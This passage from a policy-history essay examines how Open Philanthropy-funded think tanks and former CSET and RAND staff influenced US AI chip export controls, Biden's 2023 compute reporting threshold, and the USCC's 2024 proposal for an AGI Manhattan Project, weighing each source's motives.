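The evidence that officials were thinking about AGI is weaker. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Biden officials saw the restrictions as essential to winning the race to AGI, but it attributes this view to them as a group. When ChinaTalk's host asked Chhabra how much a small probability of extreme AI progress had influenced policy, he answered by describing what Anthropic's coding model could already do. Also, many people in Washington were talking about AGI by 2025, and a former official could easily use the term for what had been a looser conviction in 2021 that AI would become very powerful.

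Wanting to win a race to AGI is a hawkish motive. Carnegie's account of the export controls does not describe any official as wanting them in order to prevent accidents or a loss of human control over AI. Some of the former CSET staff may have had such worries but kept them out of the argument because they would have done little to persuade the Pentagon. These officials demonstrably brought to the White House a belief about compute that was common in AI safety circles and unusual elsewhere, and they used it to argue for beating China.

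Estevez's support didn't depend on that belief. He describes a checklist his staff went through before any major control, covering its purpose, its chance of working, enforcement, the cost to industry, the need for allies and likely retaliation. He told The Wire China that the purpose in this case was to slow "AI development for military applications in China". He has in mind autonomous weapons, faster command and better logistics, which are ordinary concerns for a defence official.

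Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, gave a more cynical explanation. He told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves", and he thinks the controls are really about economic competition. But Ball was not in the Biden administration, so his remark is better evidence of how some of its successors saw the policy than of why it was adopted.

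### Who gains from telling the story this way

By the time of these interviews, AI had become one of the biggest subjects in politics, and former officials could take pride in having anticipated it. Buchanan says he is "very proud" that the group acted before the rest of the world was paying attention. He gives the group about as much credit as anyone could, saying that a few people understood compute while everyone else was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

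Chhabra, McGuire and Sullivan still argue for the chip controls, so their accounts of the policy are not neutral. Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic, which favours tight controls, so his job gives him a reason to present the 2022 decision as a far-sighted policy on advanced AI. McGuire has moved to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and rated common arguments against the controls as fact or fiction in CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*. Sullivan is at Harvard and has criticised the Trump administration for loosening the rules.

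Officials who disliked the controls have their own reasons to slant their accounts. The Treasury's position looks better if the rule ends up speeding China's progress, and blaming a few determined people at the White House excuses the departments that eventually went along with them. Anonymity makes these motives harder to take into account, but it also lets officials describe disputes they could not discuss openly.

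Some of the apparent contradictions between officials' accounts disappear when the parts of the controls are considered separately. Estevez's claim of "continuity" with Trump and Buchanan's account of a small group of believers can't both describe the whole policy. But the first fairly describes the equipment controls and the foreign direct product rule, and the second fits the ban on AI chips.

### Chhabra's skill and Biden's instructions

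Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy and won the cooperation of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. A former Commerce official recalled that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in", and that the White House team used existing law but "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Commerce had wanted a narrower rule, so praise from its former official counts for more than praise from Chhabra's colleagues, although the rubber band remark could equally be a complaint.

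A simpler explanation is that the staff did what Biden wanted. Four people told The Wire China that he ordered his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China. The Carnegie Endowment writes that his Cold War background made him comfortable with a world divided into two camps. His advisers also took office believing that the 2020s would decide the competition, and early intelligence briefings on China's plans strengthened that belief. Biden would probably have approved some tough measure against Chinese technology no matter who ran the directorate.

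On the export controls, though, officials remember Biden asking for something "surgical". Commerce could cite that word to argue for a narrow rule, and the National Security Council could cite "jugular" to argue for a broad one. Neither instruction settled whether an ordinary Chinese internet company should be able to buy an A100. Someone had to bring the president a proposal on that question that he could approve, and then keep pushing it for more than a year while other departments and Nvidia opposed it. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that during successive crises he relied on staff who kept "banging on my door" about long-term issues, and chip controls were the first example he gave. With less persistent staff, the proposal might have stalled or been narrowed.

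One later episode suggests what Commerce would have done on its own. In 2023, when officials were revising the threshold, the department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. The White House and the three other departments involved rejected the idea, according to The Wire China. By then the stricter position had support well beyond the former CSET staff. The episode is weaker evidence about 2021, because ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime.

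OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after the rule came out. After that, officials no longer needed a small group of specialists to persuade them that AI mattered. If nobody in the White House had argued for chip controls in 2021, someone probably would have in 2023, and the rule might have come one or two years later. During that time Chinese companies could have bought H100s freely, and Nvidia would have had a larger Chinese business to defend when the proposal came. The delay might have given the Treasury and Nvidia enough time to defeat a general ban.

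## Records of funding, fellowships and government posts

Grant pages, tax filings and employment papers are a useful check on the interviews because they don't depend on anyone's memory. They also show when events happened. Open Philanthropy had committed about $102 million to CSET before the October 2022 chip rule, but most of its money for Horizon and all its known gifts to RAND came later.

### Grants before and after the chip rule

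The $55 million that launched CSET was meant to last five years. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. CSET, which by then had more than 50 full-time staff, also thanked other donors, but they gave much less. For example, the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a one-year grant of $275,000 in 2024. Without Open Philanthropy, CSET probably wouldn't have been anywhere near this size, but that doesn't mean there would have been no chip controls.

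Open Philanthropy's write-up of the launch grant contains evidence for both critics and defenders. CSET aimed in part to prepare people for "key roles within the policy community", so the later moves into the White House were part of the plan. But the foundation worried that CSET might bring "premature regulatory attention" to AI, and it did not mention restricting China. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He joined the White House in March 2021, and the foundation made the $38.9 million grant five months later, so it was evidently willing to support CSET without him.

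RAND received its first gift for AI work in April 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million for a training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million that October. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* says that Matheny could spend the October gift as he chose, and that some of it went to a new centre for China studies. Later gifts brought the total for AI and emerging technology to at least $32 million, and RAND received a separate $14 million for biosecurity. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a summary of tax filings, attributes to Good Ventures $39.3 million of the $50 million in grants that RAND received between 2020 and 2024. These filings leave out government contracts.

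The RAND money came after Matheny's government post, and too late to influence the October 2022 rule. Open Philanthropy explained the April 2023 gift by saying that it was impressed by Matheny's past work, including his work in the White House.

CNAS, the think tank that published a 2023 objection to the breadth of the chip controls, received $5.1 million from Open Philanthropy over three years for AI policy work, and later another $8.3 million. An earlier grant of about $101,000 paid for a CNAS working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on preventing miscalculation with military AI. Open Philanthropy also paid former Navy secretary Richard Danzig to write *Technology Roulette*, a report on the risks of losing control of advanced technology, and then to present its ideas to US officials and foreign security leaders. These grants funded efforts to calm military competition,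 but they were far smaller than CSET's.

Money explicitly for chip controls appears only later. In May 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025) announced a project to find out why the controls were failing and to strengthen their enforcement. That year the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank whose work includes compute governance, received $11.5 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. By then safety-motivated donors were clearly helping to sustain the chip controls, whatever part they had played in starting them.

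| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launch |
| January and August 2021 | CSET | $46.9 million | General support |
| 2022 | First Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million | Salaries |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Training programme and research fund |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | The same, plus a graduate school and China studies |
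| 2023 | Horizon | $11.8 million | Not stated |
| May 2025 | Institute for Security and Technology | Not stated | Enforcement of chip controls |
| 2025 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million | General support |

### Horizon's fellows and Buchanan's salary

The fellowship money paid for people to work inside government. In the Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022. By October 2023 its fellows worked for the three senators who led on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a licence before developing advanced AI. Current or former fellows were also at the Defense, Homeland Security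 and State departments.

Horizon later placed fellows in both parties' offices. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Horizon's funding has also broadened. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave the most, $11.8 million. The next two largest funders, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, pass on money for other donors, so the filings don't identify the original donors.

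A few fellows worked directly on export controls. According to Horizon's own profiles, one supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied whether the controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology while at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it.

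Horizon says it does not choose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Some fellows have since published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. The programme probably attracted people who already took the risks seriously, but it doesn't seem to have required them to.

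The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on issues that matter to their funders. Open Philanthropy replies that other organizations, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows.

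Ben Buchanan entered the White House under the same law, but on different terms. The Washington Examiner obtained documents showing that Matheny brought him in and that Georgetown continued to pay his salary and benefits (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). The federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, so taxpayers, rather than CSET's donors, paid for his work. Buchanan told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

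The Examiner also points out that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration, and that Anthropic later campaigned to keep the chip controls. This is a reasonable argument for disclosure but poor evidence about motive, since Buchanan had been arguing for controls on AI hardware since 2019, before Anthropic existed.

### The compute threshold in Biden's 2023 order

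Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 is a better test of the advocates' influence than the chip rule, because China hawks had little reason to want its compute provisions. Section 4 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The reports had to cover training plans, the security of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and safety test results.

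For a sense of scale, Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a real training run achieves 40% of that, 25,000 of these chips would take

10^26 ÷ (25,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

No model released by October 2023 was publicly known to have used enough computing power to reach the threshold. The threshold was therefore a way to monitor the next generation of models while leaving nearly all other developers alone. Companies above it had to file a report but did not need permission to continue.

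The customer checks dealt with a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company could rent computing power from a cloud provider and train a model on American chips that it was not allowed to buy. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

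The advocates can take less credit for the identity checks on foreign cloud customers than for the reporting threshold. President Trump ordered the checks on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, because hackers were renting American servers. Biden's order added the reports on AI training. That addition, unlike the checks themselves, has no obvious cause that predates the officials from CSET.

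Neither measure lasted. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers above the threshold, but it had finalized neither that rule nor the customer checks when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The November 2026 restrictions on remote access to chips now cover some of the same customers in a different way.

### What RAND's staff contributed

RAND had been promoting a stronger policy for months. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. According to Bordelon, Alstott stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said this was because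 the plan was not final.

The fullest public account of RAND's part in the order is a letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. Cruz was hostile, and much of his letter accuses the Biden administration of censoring social media. His account of the drafting relies mainly on a December 2023 Politico investigation, which found that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in Section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

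Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements can be true if his staff did the drafting. Matheny also had reason to stress the work's importance to his staff, and RAND's spokesperson had reason to make it sound routine during a Senate inquiry. CSET likewise had reason to play up its influence in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), which credits its researchers with shaping debates on export controls, because the report's readers include donors.

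Cruz also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. The hearing took place only six weeks before Biden signed the order, so Alstott may have been recommending measures he had already drafted privately for the White House.

The drafts are much stronger evidence than anything on the October 2022 rule, for which nobody has produced text that a think tank passed to the government. They support the claim that RAND influenced the order's design. After ChatGPT, the White House would very probably have issued some order on AI even without RAND. It had already published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote it, told Bordelon that the focus on cataclysmic risk was "speculative science fiction". Officials who shared that view would have had little reason to adopt a rule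 based on the number of operations in a training run.

The AI companies are the main alternative source of influence on the policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI, and critics thought that licences would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that such rules would burden those companies most. The industry was divided, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Even if the White House had listened only to OpenAI, it might still have adopted something like the reporting threshold.

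The advocates got less than they wanted, whoever deserves the credit for the order. Alstott and Matheny had both argued for licences, but the order required only reports and was in force for less than 15 months. Even if there would have been no such rule without the advocates, they can be credited with at most those 15 months of it. Other lawmakers did borrow the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, including in California's SB 1047, a safety-testing bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

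Lawfare attributes the order's end largely to the argument that regulation would help China. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Cruz's objections were mostly about free speech and favours for big companies, but the China argument helped end the policy that the advocates had most clearly influenced.

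### Schmidt, the contractors and the AI companies

Like Open Philanthropy, the donor Eric Schmidt had people in the White House. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes reporting that his philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff at the White House science office, including its future chief of staff. Schmidt was also a large investor in AI companies. After NSCAI closed, he backed the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that continued the commission's work on technology competition with China. Venkatasubramanian thought that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook". Unlike Open Philanthropy, Schmidt's organisations made competition with China their main subject.

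*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) puts most of the emphasis on industry, tracing how technology companies spread the story of an AI race with China and what they asked for each time. According to Liu's summary in Transformer, defence contractors used the story to sell AI to the armed forces. Palantir and Scale AI, two such contractors, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, which rose from a request of about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over this period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale one worth $249 million.

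The AI companies and their investors more often used the story of a race with China to argue against regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and cited the race as a reason for more data centres and looser copyright rules. By May 2025 both parties were using this language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator at the same hearing, each saying that America must beat China.

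Chipmakers had the opposite interest on export controls. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also resisted tighter rules. Anthropic was the main exception among the large companies. The industry did much to make China the standard argument in Washington, but most of it did not ask for chip controls. Its lobbying therefore explains the pressure for military spending and deregulation much better than it explains the October 2022 rule.

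*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats. It quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The phrase "US-associated actors" could include CSET and RAND.

*When the Chips Are Down* is also connected to one side of the dispute. Hashim edits the magazine Transformer, and Coefficient Giving funds both Transformer and the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. Most of the paper's examples are advertisements, testimony and public contracts, which anyone can check, so its emphasis is more likely to be a problem than its accuracy. Like the articles that accuse the advocates, the paper doesn't establish what the government would have done otherwise.

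### Replaceable staff

Donors tend to fund people with good prospects. Given the earlier careers of Matheny and CSET's founding team, several of them would probably have returned to government under one president or another, even without the grant. Donors also tend to fund people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner concedes in an article critical of the arrangement.

Government offices also choose whether to take a fellow, and a senator who wants an AI fellow usually already plans to work on AI. The offices that write AI bills would therefore probably have AI fellows even if the fellows changed nothing. Comparing similar offices with and without a fellow, or the same office before and after one arrived, would be more informative than listing the fellows in those offices.

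The harder problem is that someone else would have filled the job. The official should therefore be compared with the likely replacement, not with an empty chair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip ban has a 60% chance with a certain official in post, 45% with the likely replacement and 20% with the post vacant. The official's influence is 15 percentage points, not 40. If a donor's grants raised the official's chance of getting the job from 70% to 90%, the donor's influence through that appointment is

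0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points

How replaceable the officials were depends on who else was available. Bordelon found that supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy's network both attributed its growth partly to Washington's shortage of staff who understood technology. This shortage made it easier for fellows to find places, and it made the people already there harder to replace, especially in 2021. By late 2023 many more people in Washington were working on AI, and a congressional office that lost its Horizon fellow could have asked TechCongress for another.

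Other hires might also have been more hawkish. Schmidt's network was the most obvious alternative source of White House staff and already had people in the science office. If people from that network had taken the posts that went to CSET's staff, the government might have been slower to restrict AI chips but more eager to spend on military AI, and less likely to ask American companies for reports on their largest training runs.

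Matheny, Buchanan and Alstott were also harder to replace as a group than individually. Matheny hired Buchanan. Alstott worked with Matheny in the White House and later drafted text for the White House while at RAND. Someone else in Matheny's job would probably have hired from a different circle. Comparing each of them with a substitute while leaving the other two in place would therefore underestimate what the three changed together.

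## Where the proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project came from

On 19 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) urged Congress to start a race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. It holds hearings and makes recommendations but can't make policy.

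Safety advocates seem to have influenced this proposal much less than the chip controls. One commissioner has said that he suggested it, and there is no public evidence that a safety organisation asked for it. The most plausible link to the safety movement is Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness", which came out five months before the proposal.

### What the commission asked for

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the commission's annual report, recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing ..." AGI. The executive summary, USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), puts this first among the ten most important of the report's 32 recommendations. All 12 commissioners voted for the report as a whole, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each of them felt about AGI.

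One of the commission's two specific requests was for "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, so that the executive branch could pay leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies to pursue the goal. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, and companies are more willing to build data centres for a customer that can commit for longer.

The other request was for a "DX rating", the higher of two priority ratings that the Pentagon can give to an order. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others. A DX rating for items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" could require a maker of chips or electrical equipment to serve the AGI project ahead of its commercial customers.

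The recommendation gives no budget or deadline and sets no conditions on safety or laboratory security. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". He compared it to the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project, which he described as contracts with industry. But the Army ran the Manhattan Project, and the government owned its main plants. The commission's version sounds more like a very large procurement programme.

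### How little of the report supports it

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the report the day it came out, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the passages that recommend racing to build it.

The technology chapter has a long section on AI, covering chips, cloud computing, language models, data and military uses. Much of its evidence suggests that the United States was ahead. It cites industry insiders who thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and the chairman of Alibaba, who said at least two years. It also cites analysts who thought two Chinese models had roughly caught up with GPT-4 by June 2024. These comparisons are all of existing products, and none concerns a Chinese programme to build AGI. The chapter also states that national-security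 uses of AI will probably need only "a fraction" of the infrastructure that commercial uses need, which is hard to reconcile with a wartime crash programme.

Commissioner Jacob Helberg went further than the report, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong 2024). Lovely found no support for this claim in the report. Lovely thought the targets in China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 looked like ordinary industrial growth.

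In a comment on Lovely's article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern cited Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had recently met officials, investors and researchers in China. Hsu had found no interest in an AI arms race, and a quiet confidence that China could catch up later with whatever the Americans built. His account is one visitor's impression, but it is more persuasive because he is usually hawkish.

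Lovely also listed mistakes. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. It claims that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text". The recommendation itself defines AGI both as AI that is "as good as or better than" people and as AI that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, so it's unclear what the programme would have to achieve. (Lovely made a slip too, giving the report 344 endnotes when the technology chapter alone has more than 600.)

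One reader objected that such mistakes hardly matter, because someone can get the details wrong and still be right that AGI would be enormously important. The reader also thought a public plan from 2017 was poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. Lovely replied that if the commission couldn't find evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, that was fairly convincing evidence against one.

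This argument is weak because the commission did not look hard for such evidence. None of its six hearings that year was about AGI, so the lack of evidence reflects how the commission arrived at the recommendation more than it reflects anything about China. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Leland Miller says that commissioners usually set the agenda, while the staff do the research and often object when a claim lacks evidence. The AGI proposal seems to have come from a commissioner, with very little of that research behind it.

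### Kuiken and Helberg

In a February 2025 interview with Axios, Kuiken described what he had told his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table". This is the best evidence of where the recommendation came from, but it is one man's account, given just after DeepSeek's success had made the proposal look far-sighted. However, the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, took part in the same interview, and Kuiken probably would not have claimed a colleague's idea in front of Schriver.

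Kuiken's argument didn't depend on evidence that China was racing. He had told the commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that the country had pulled ahead. He told Axios that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to get there first. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said that there were "definitely risks along the way", but that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. This is a hawk's answer, because it is about which government has AGI, while someone mainly worried about loss of control would ask whether anyone could control it.

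The source of Kuiken's idea is unknown. He had worked in Congress for two decades, including as senior national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, who appointed him to the commission. Schumer's Senate allies on AI had Horizon fellows, and in 2023 Schumer held private forums on AI attended by the heads of AI companies and by safety advocates. Kuiken could have heard about AGI from either group, or read about it in a newspaper, since by 2024 OpenAI had been saying for years that it meant to build AGI.

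Helberg defended the proposal in the press on the day it came out, so he is easily mistaken for its author. He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, and he suggested faster permits for data centres as one way for government and industry to work together. These facts fit the earlier account of companies promoting a race with China, but they don't show that Palantir asked for the recommendation. Helberg later took a senior post in Trump's State Department.

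### Earlier versions of the idea

Several people had proposed something similar before the commission did.

| Date | Possible source | What it proposed or claimed | Link to the commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | China had an AGI project, so OpenAI needed government money | None known |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" | A government AGI project, to stay ahead of China | Timing and similar language |
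| July 2024 | Draft executive order by allies of Trump | Several "Manhattan Projects" for military technology | Timing and similar language |
| 2024 | Kuiken | A project to make the United States first to AGI | His own account |
| November 2024 | Helberg | Defended the proposal in public | Commissioner |

Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. An official who looked into the claim about China reportedly found no evidence for it. If Altman did say this, the idea that the United States should answer a Chinese AGI programme with its own is at least seven years older than the commission's report, and an AI company used it to ask for government money before CSET existed.

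OpenAI was still asking for government support in November 2024. A week before the commission's report, it published a plan for American AI that called for more public funding, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned a Washington think tank of a "compute gap". Lovely compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

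People around Trump also used the Manhattan Project analogy in the draft order of July 2024, but they applied it to military technology rather than AGI, and they also wanted a review of burdensome AI regulations. The phrase is weak evidence of who influenced whom, because Americans have for decades used the Manhattan Project as a model for ambitious government research.

### What Aschenbrenner argued

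"Situational Awareness" is the only item in the table with a strong connection to the safety movement. Aschenbrenner released the book-length essay on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). He argued that AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2027 if computing power and algorithms kept improving at the same rate. He predicted that AGI systems would then take over AI research and might produce superintelligence within about a year, which would give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage.

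He thought China could still win by stealing the American companies' algorithms and trained models, whose security he considered very poor, and then building power stations and data centres faster than the United States. He therefore wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets as seriously as the armed forces protect theirs, and to build their largest data centres in the United States.

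Aschenbrenner also thought that private companies could not manage superintelligence alone. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes him as "a big believer in the American private sector" who would almost never favour heavy government involvement in industry. But he expected the government to absorb the leading laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028. Dubach calls this nationalisation, although Aschenbrenner's essay also imagined a looser arrangement, like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

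Safety was part of his reason for wanting the United States to stay ahead. He argued that with a lead of a year or two, the country could slow down and solve the problem of controlling superintelligent systems, but that with only a few months it would have to rush. This resembles the argument that chip controls give American developers time to be careful. His argument depends on the leader stopping to use its lead, which a programme "dedicated to racing" would make harder.

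Aschenbrenner had close ties to the people he partly disagreed with. He had worked for the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived foundation run by effective altruists, and then on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He thanks Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, in the essay's acknowledgements. These ties do not mean that Karnofsky or anyone else at Open Philanthropy agreed with him.

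His essay was widely read, and Ivanka Trump recommended it online that September. The commissioners had time to read it, because their report covers events up to 11 October. But Kuiken doesn't mention the essay in the Axios interview, and the recommendation contains nothing that could only have come from it. Both the essay and the recommendation include government contracts, but the US government buys most of its technology through contracts, so this overlap is weak evidence of a link.

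The differences between Aschenbrenner's essay and the commission's recommendation are more informative than the similarities. His most urgent demand was to secure the laboratories against Chinese spies, but the recommendation includes nothing about security or keeping AGI under control. If the commissioners did borrow from the essay, they adopted its idea of a race to AGI and left out most of what a safety advocate would have added.

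An estimate of the advocates' influence therefore depends on how much the essay affected Kuiken and his colleagues and whether Aschenbrenner counts as a safety advocate, both of which are uncertain. Even if he does count as one, a defence official who had never heard of AI alignment could have made Kuiken's argument about being first.

### The witnesses

The commission heard from 59 witnesses in 2024. The hearing on emerging technologies on 1 February would have been the obvious place for safety organisations to argue publicly for an AGI project. One reader searched the report's list of testimony for people close to EA and found only two, both from CSET. After a quick look at their testimony, the reader thought that neither clearly argued for or against an arms race.

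That count depends on who is included. USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) lists nine witnesses at the February hearing. Five of them worked for organisations that had taken money from Open Philanthropy (two at CSET, two at RAND and one at CNAS).

But their subjects had little to do with AGI. Jack Corrigan of CSET spoke on a panel about the risks of Chinese information technology in the United States, and the RAND and CNAS witnesses spoke on one about China's military use of AI and quantum technology. Ngor Luong, the other CSET witness, reviewed Chinese investment in AI, the rules that govern it, and new American limits on investment in Chinese technology, according to CSET's summary. The hearing also took place four months before "Situational Awareness" came out.

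The commission's technology chapter often cites CSET's work, some of which makes China look weaker. It cites CSET's finding that most of the government-backed funds China uses to invest in strategic industries "fail to live up to their ambitions", and its conclusion that a Huawei AI chip had improved less than advertised. A footnote quotes Helen Toner of CSET and two co-authors, who had warned that a Chinese model with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 was not necessarily better. The commissioners recommended a race even though they evidently had access to CSET's more sceptical research.

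### The argument on the EA Forum

The recommendation upset many effective altruists. One wrote on the EA Forum that they had spent all day crying about it, and blamed the movement for helping to launch Aschenbrenner's career. Others replied that most effective altruists opposed an arms race, and that his mentors had surely not hoped for one. A later section discusses whether people who teach or fund someone are responsible for what that person goes on to do.

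The more informative dispute was about what effective altruists in Washington had been saying in private. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a discussion site close to the AI safety movement, guessed that "we" were at least somewhat responsible. He had heard that many policy people close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, and that several leading figures "basically agreed with the China part of situational awareness".

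He described this as a rumour with about a 50% chance of being true, and invited Jason Matheny and senior people at Open Philanthropy to clarify their views. He was about 80% confident that Dario Amodei had long been hawkish and that Anthropic had justified its work on more capable models partly by citing the need to beat China.

Another participant, by contrast, recalled that CSET under Matheny was known for trying to calm fears of China. By this account, CSET published early research showing that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed, and effective altruists supported that work because they thought exaggerated fears would contribute to an arms race. The footnotes in the commission's chapter are consistent with this account, as is Open Philanthropy's stated reason for funding CSET.

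The two sides then argued over whether export controls counted as hawkish. One participant called them a "pretty central example" and a natural precursor to the commission's report. The defender of CSET replied that they were more ambiguous, because they held China back without necessarily pushing the United States towards AGI. Both were partly right. The controls and the Manhattan Project are both meant to keep China behind, but a person can consistently support the controls because they buy time and oppose the project because it would waste that time.

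Some participants thought the movement had split. Most effective altruists who wrote online opposed racing China, while many of those in government or at the head of AI companies accepted it. One explanation was that people changed their views after moving to Washington, where anyone who said that AI would be extremely powerful but that there was no hurry to beat China to it lost a lot of credibility. Others remembered "we need to beat China" as a common view throughout the movement until around the release of ChatGPT, so the people in Washington might have kept an older opinion.

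Another suggestion was that safety writing could have encouraged a race by accident. Essays for a general audience often said that the United States could not just slow down, because China would carry on. A congressional adviser who accepted that AGI was coming, and that an agreement with China was nearly impossible, might reasonably conclude that the United States should hurry. The commission's reasoning resembles this, but that is weak evidence of influence, because nearly everyone else who has asked Congress for money to compete with China has reasoned in a similar way.

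The dispute is weak evidence that safety advocates influenced the recommendation. Even if Habryka's rumours were true, they would show only that some safety-minded people in Washington agreed with the commission or would not have argued against it, not that any of them spoke to a commissioner.

### Opponents and supporters in the safety movement

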